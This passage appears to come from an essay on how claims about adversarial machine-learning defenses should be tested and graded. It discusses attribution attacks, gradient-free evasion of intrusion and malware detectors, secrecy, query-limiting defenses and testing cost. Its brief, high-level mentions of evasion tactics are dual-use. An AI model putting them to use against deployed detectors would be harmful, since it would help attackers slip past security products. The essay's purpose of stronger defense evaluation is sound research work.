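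The claim that an informed attacker can't seriously distort an explanation averaged over several methods is broken, since the designers' own attack removed 86% of the attribution from the part of the photograph it targeted. The weaker claim, that the average is harder to distort than any single method, held against that attack. But it has only been tested with this one attack, by the people who proposed the defense, and an outside test that let every attack change the photographs by the same amount might overturn it.

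### Objections to the standard

No finite number of failed attacks proves a defense safe. As Athalye and colleagues point out, an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does. This is why the third grade names the attacks and their dates. Even without a proof, such a grade can help a user choose among defenses. In 2018, the same researchers defeated or damaged seven of nine defenses but could not weaken the claims for the other two, both of which used adversarial training.

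A more practical objection is that real attackers are less capable than the ones in these tests. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) compared research on adversarial machine learning with practice. They could not identify a real attacker who used gradients to craft an attack, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) says that outsiders usually can't query a network intrusion detector or see its gradients, and that they can't change traffic features freely because the features constrain one another. On this view, simple changes made blindly are the more realistic threat, and the drawbacks of most defenses against gradient attacks outweigh the benefits.

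This is a good argument for choosing the attacker to fit the product. A vendor whose detector sits inside a customer's network may reasonably claim protection only against outsiders who can't query it. But an attacker who knows the defense can exploit it without the model's gradients, for example by averaging 100 noisy reports or by moving a threshold because noise has shifted the values. A product that returns gradient explanations also computes gradients for the attacker.

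Attackers without gradients may be able to find similar changes by trial and error. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used a gradient-guided search, but it also describes an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one. That description is an assumption, and it leaves open how many attempts the attacker would need. The lack of known cases is weak evidence against such attacks, since victims may see a file that got through without learning how its author made it.

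Secrecy and cost are legitimate layers of protection in a product, and a vendor has no duty to publish its settings. Kerckhoffs's principle allows secrets, as long as the claimed protection survives when the attacker learns the design. A secret key for fixed noise fits the principle because the vendor can change it, although each new key gives the attacker another draw of the noise to average. Athalye and colleagues accept that some parts of a defense may stay secret, but they would assume that the attacker at least knows the model's architecture and training method and can send queries. A vendor can hide the architecture and training method too, but it shouldn't count that secrecy toward the protection it claims.

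Whether a claim should include a limit on the attacker's resources depends on the resource. Athalye and colleagues reject limits on computing power, since a defense is no more robust because an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. Queries are different because the vendor can count and refuse them. Some defenses remember past queries and reject new ones that look too similar. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) reports that two of them, Blacklight and PIHA, had been remarkably successful against the best existing attacks, but concludes that this type of defense is not yet secure. A claim based on query limits therefore needs testing, like any other, against an attacker who knows how the product recognizes similar queries and who may use several accounts.

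The last objection is that full tests cost too much, especially for a small vendor or a university group. Planted records reduce the work because testers need only 64 models, about a three-hundredth of the 20,000 that Aerni and colleagues trained to measure every image separately. Testers can also start with attacks that take little work. Six of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested showed serious weaknesses against a strong standard attack that was not tailored to them. For hardened explanations, testers can then retrain an existing attack on the new outputs and average repeated answers, which also takes little work.

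Skilled labor is the main expense, because someone has to study each defense and work out where it might fail. Access to the code makes this easier, and outside researchers have repeatedly done the work without being asked. Training even 64 copies of a large detector may be infeasible if each copy takes weeks, and records cannot be planted in a model that is already trained. A vendor in that position can still sell its product, but its privacy claim is graded "untested".
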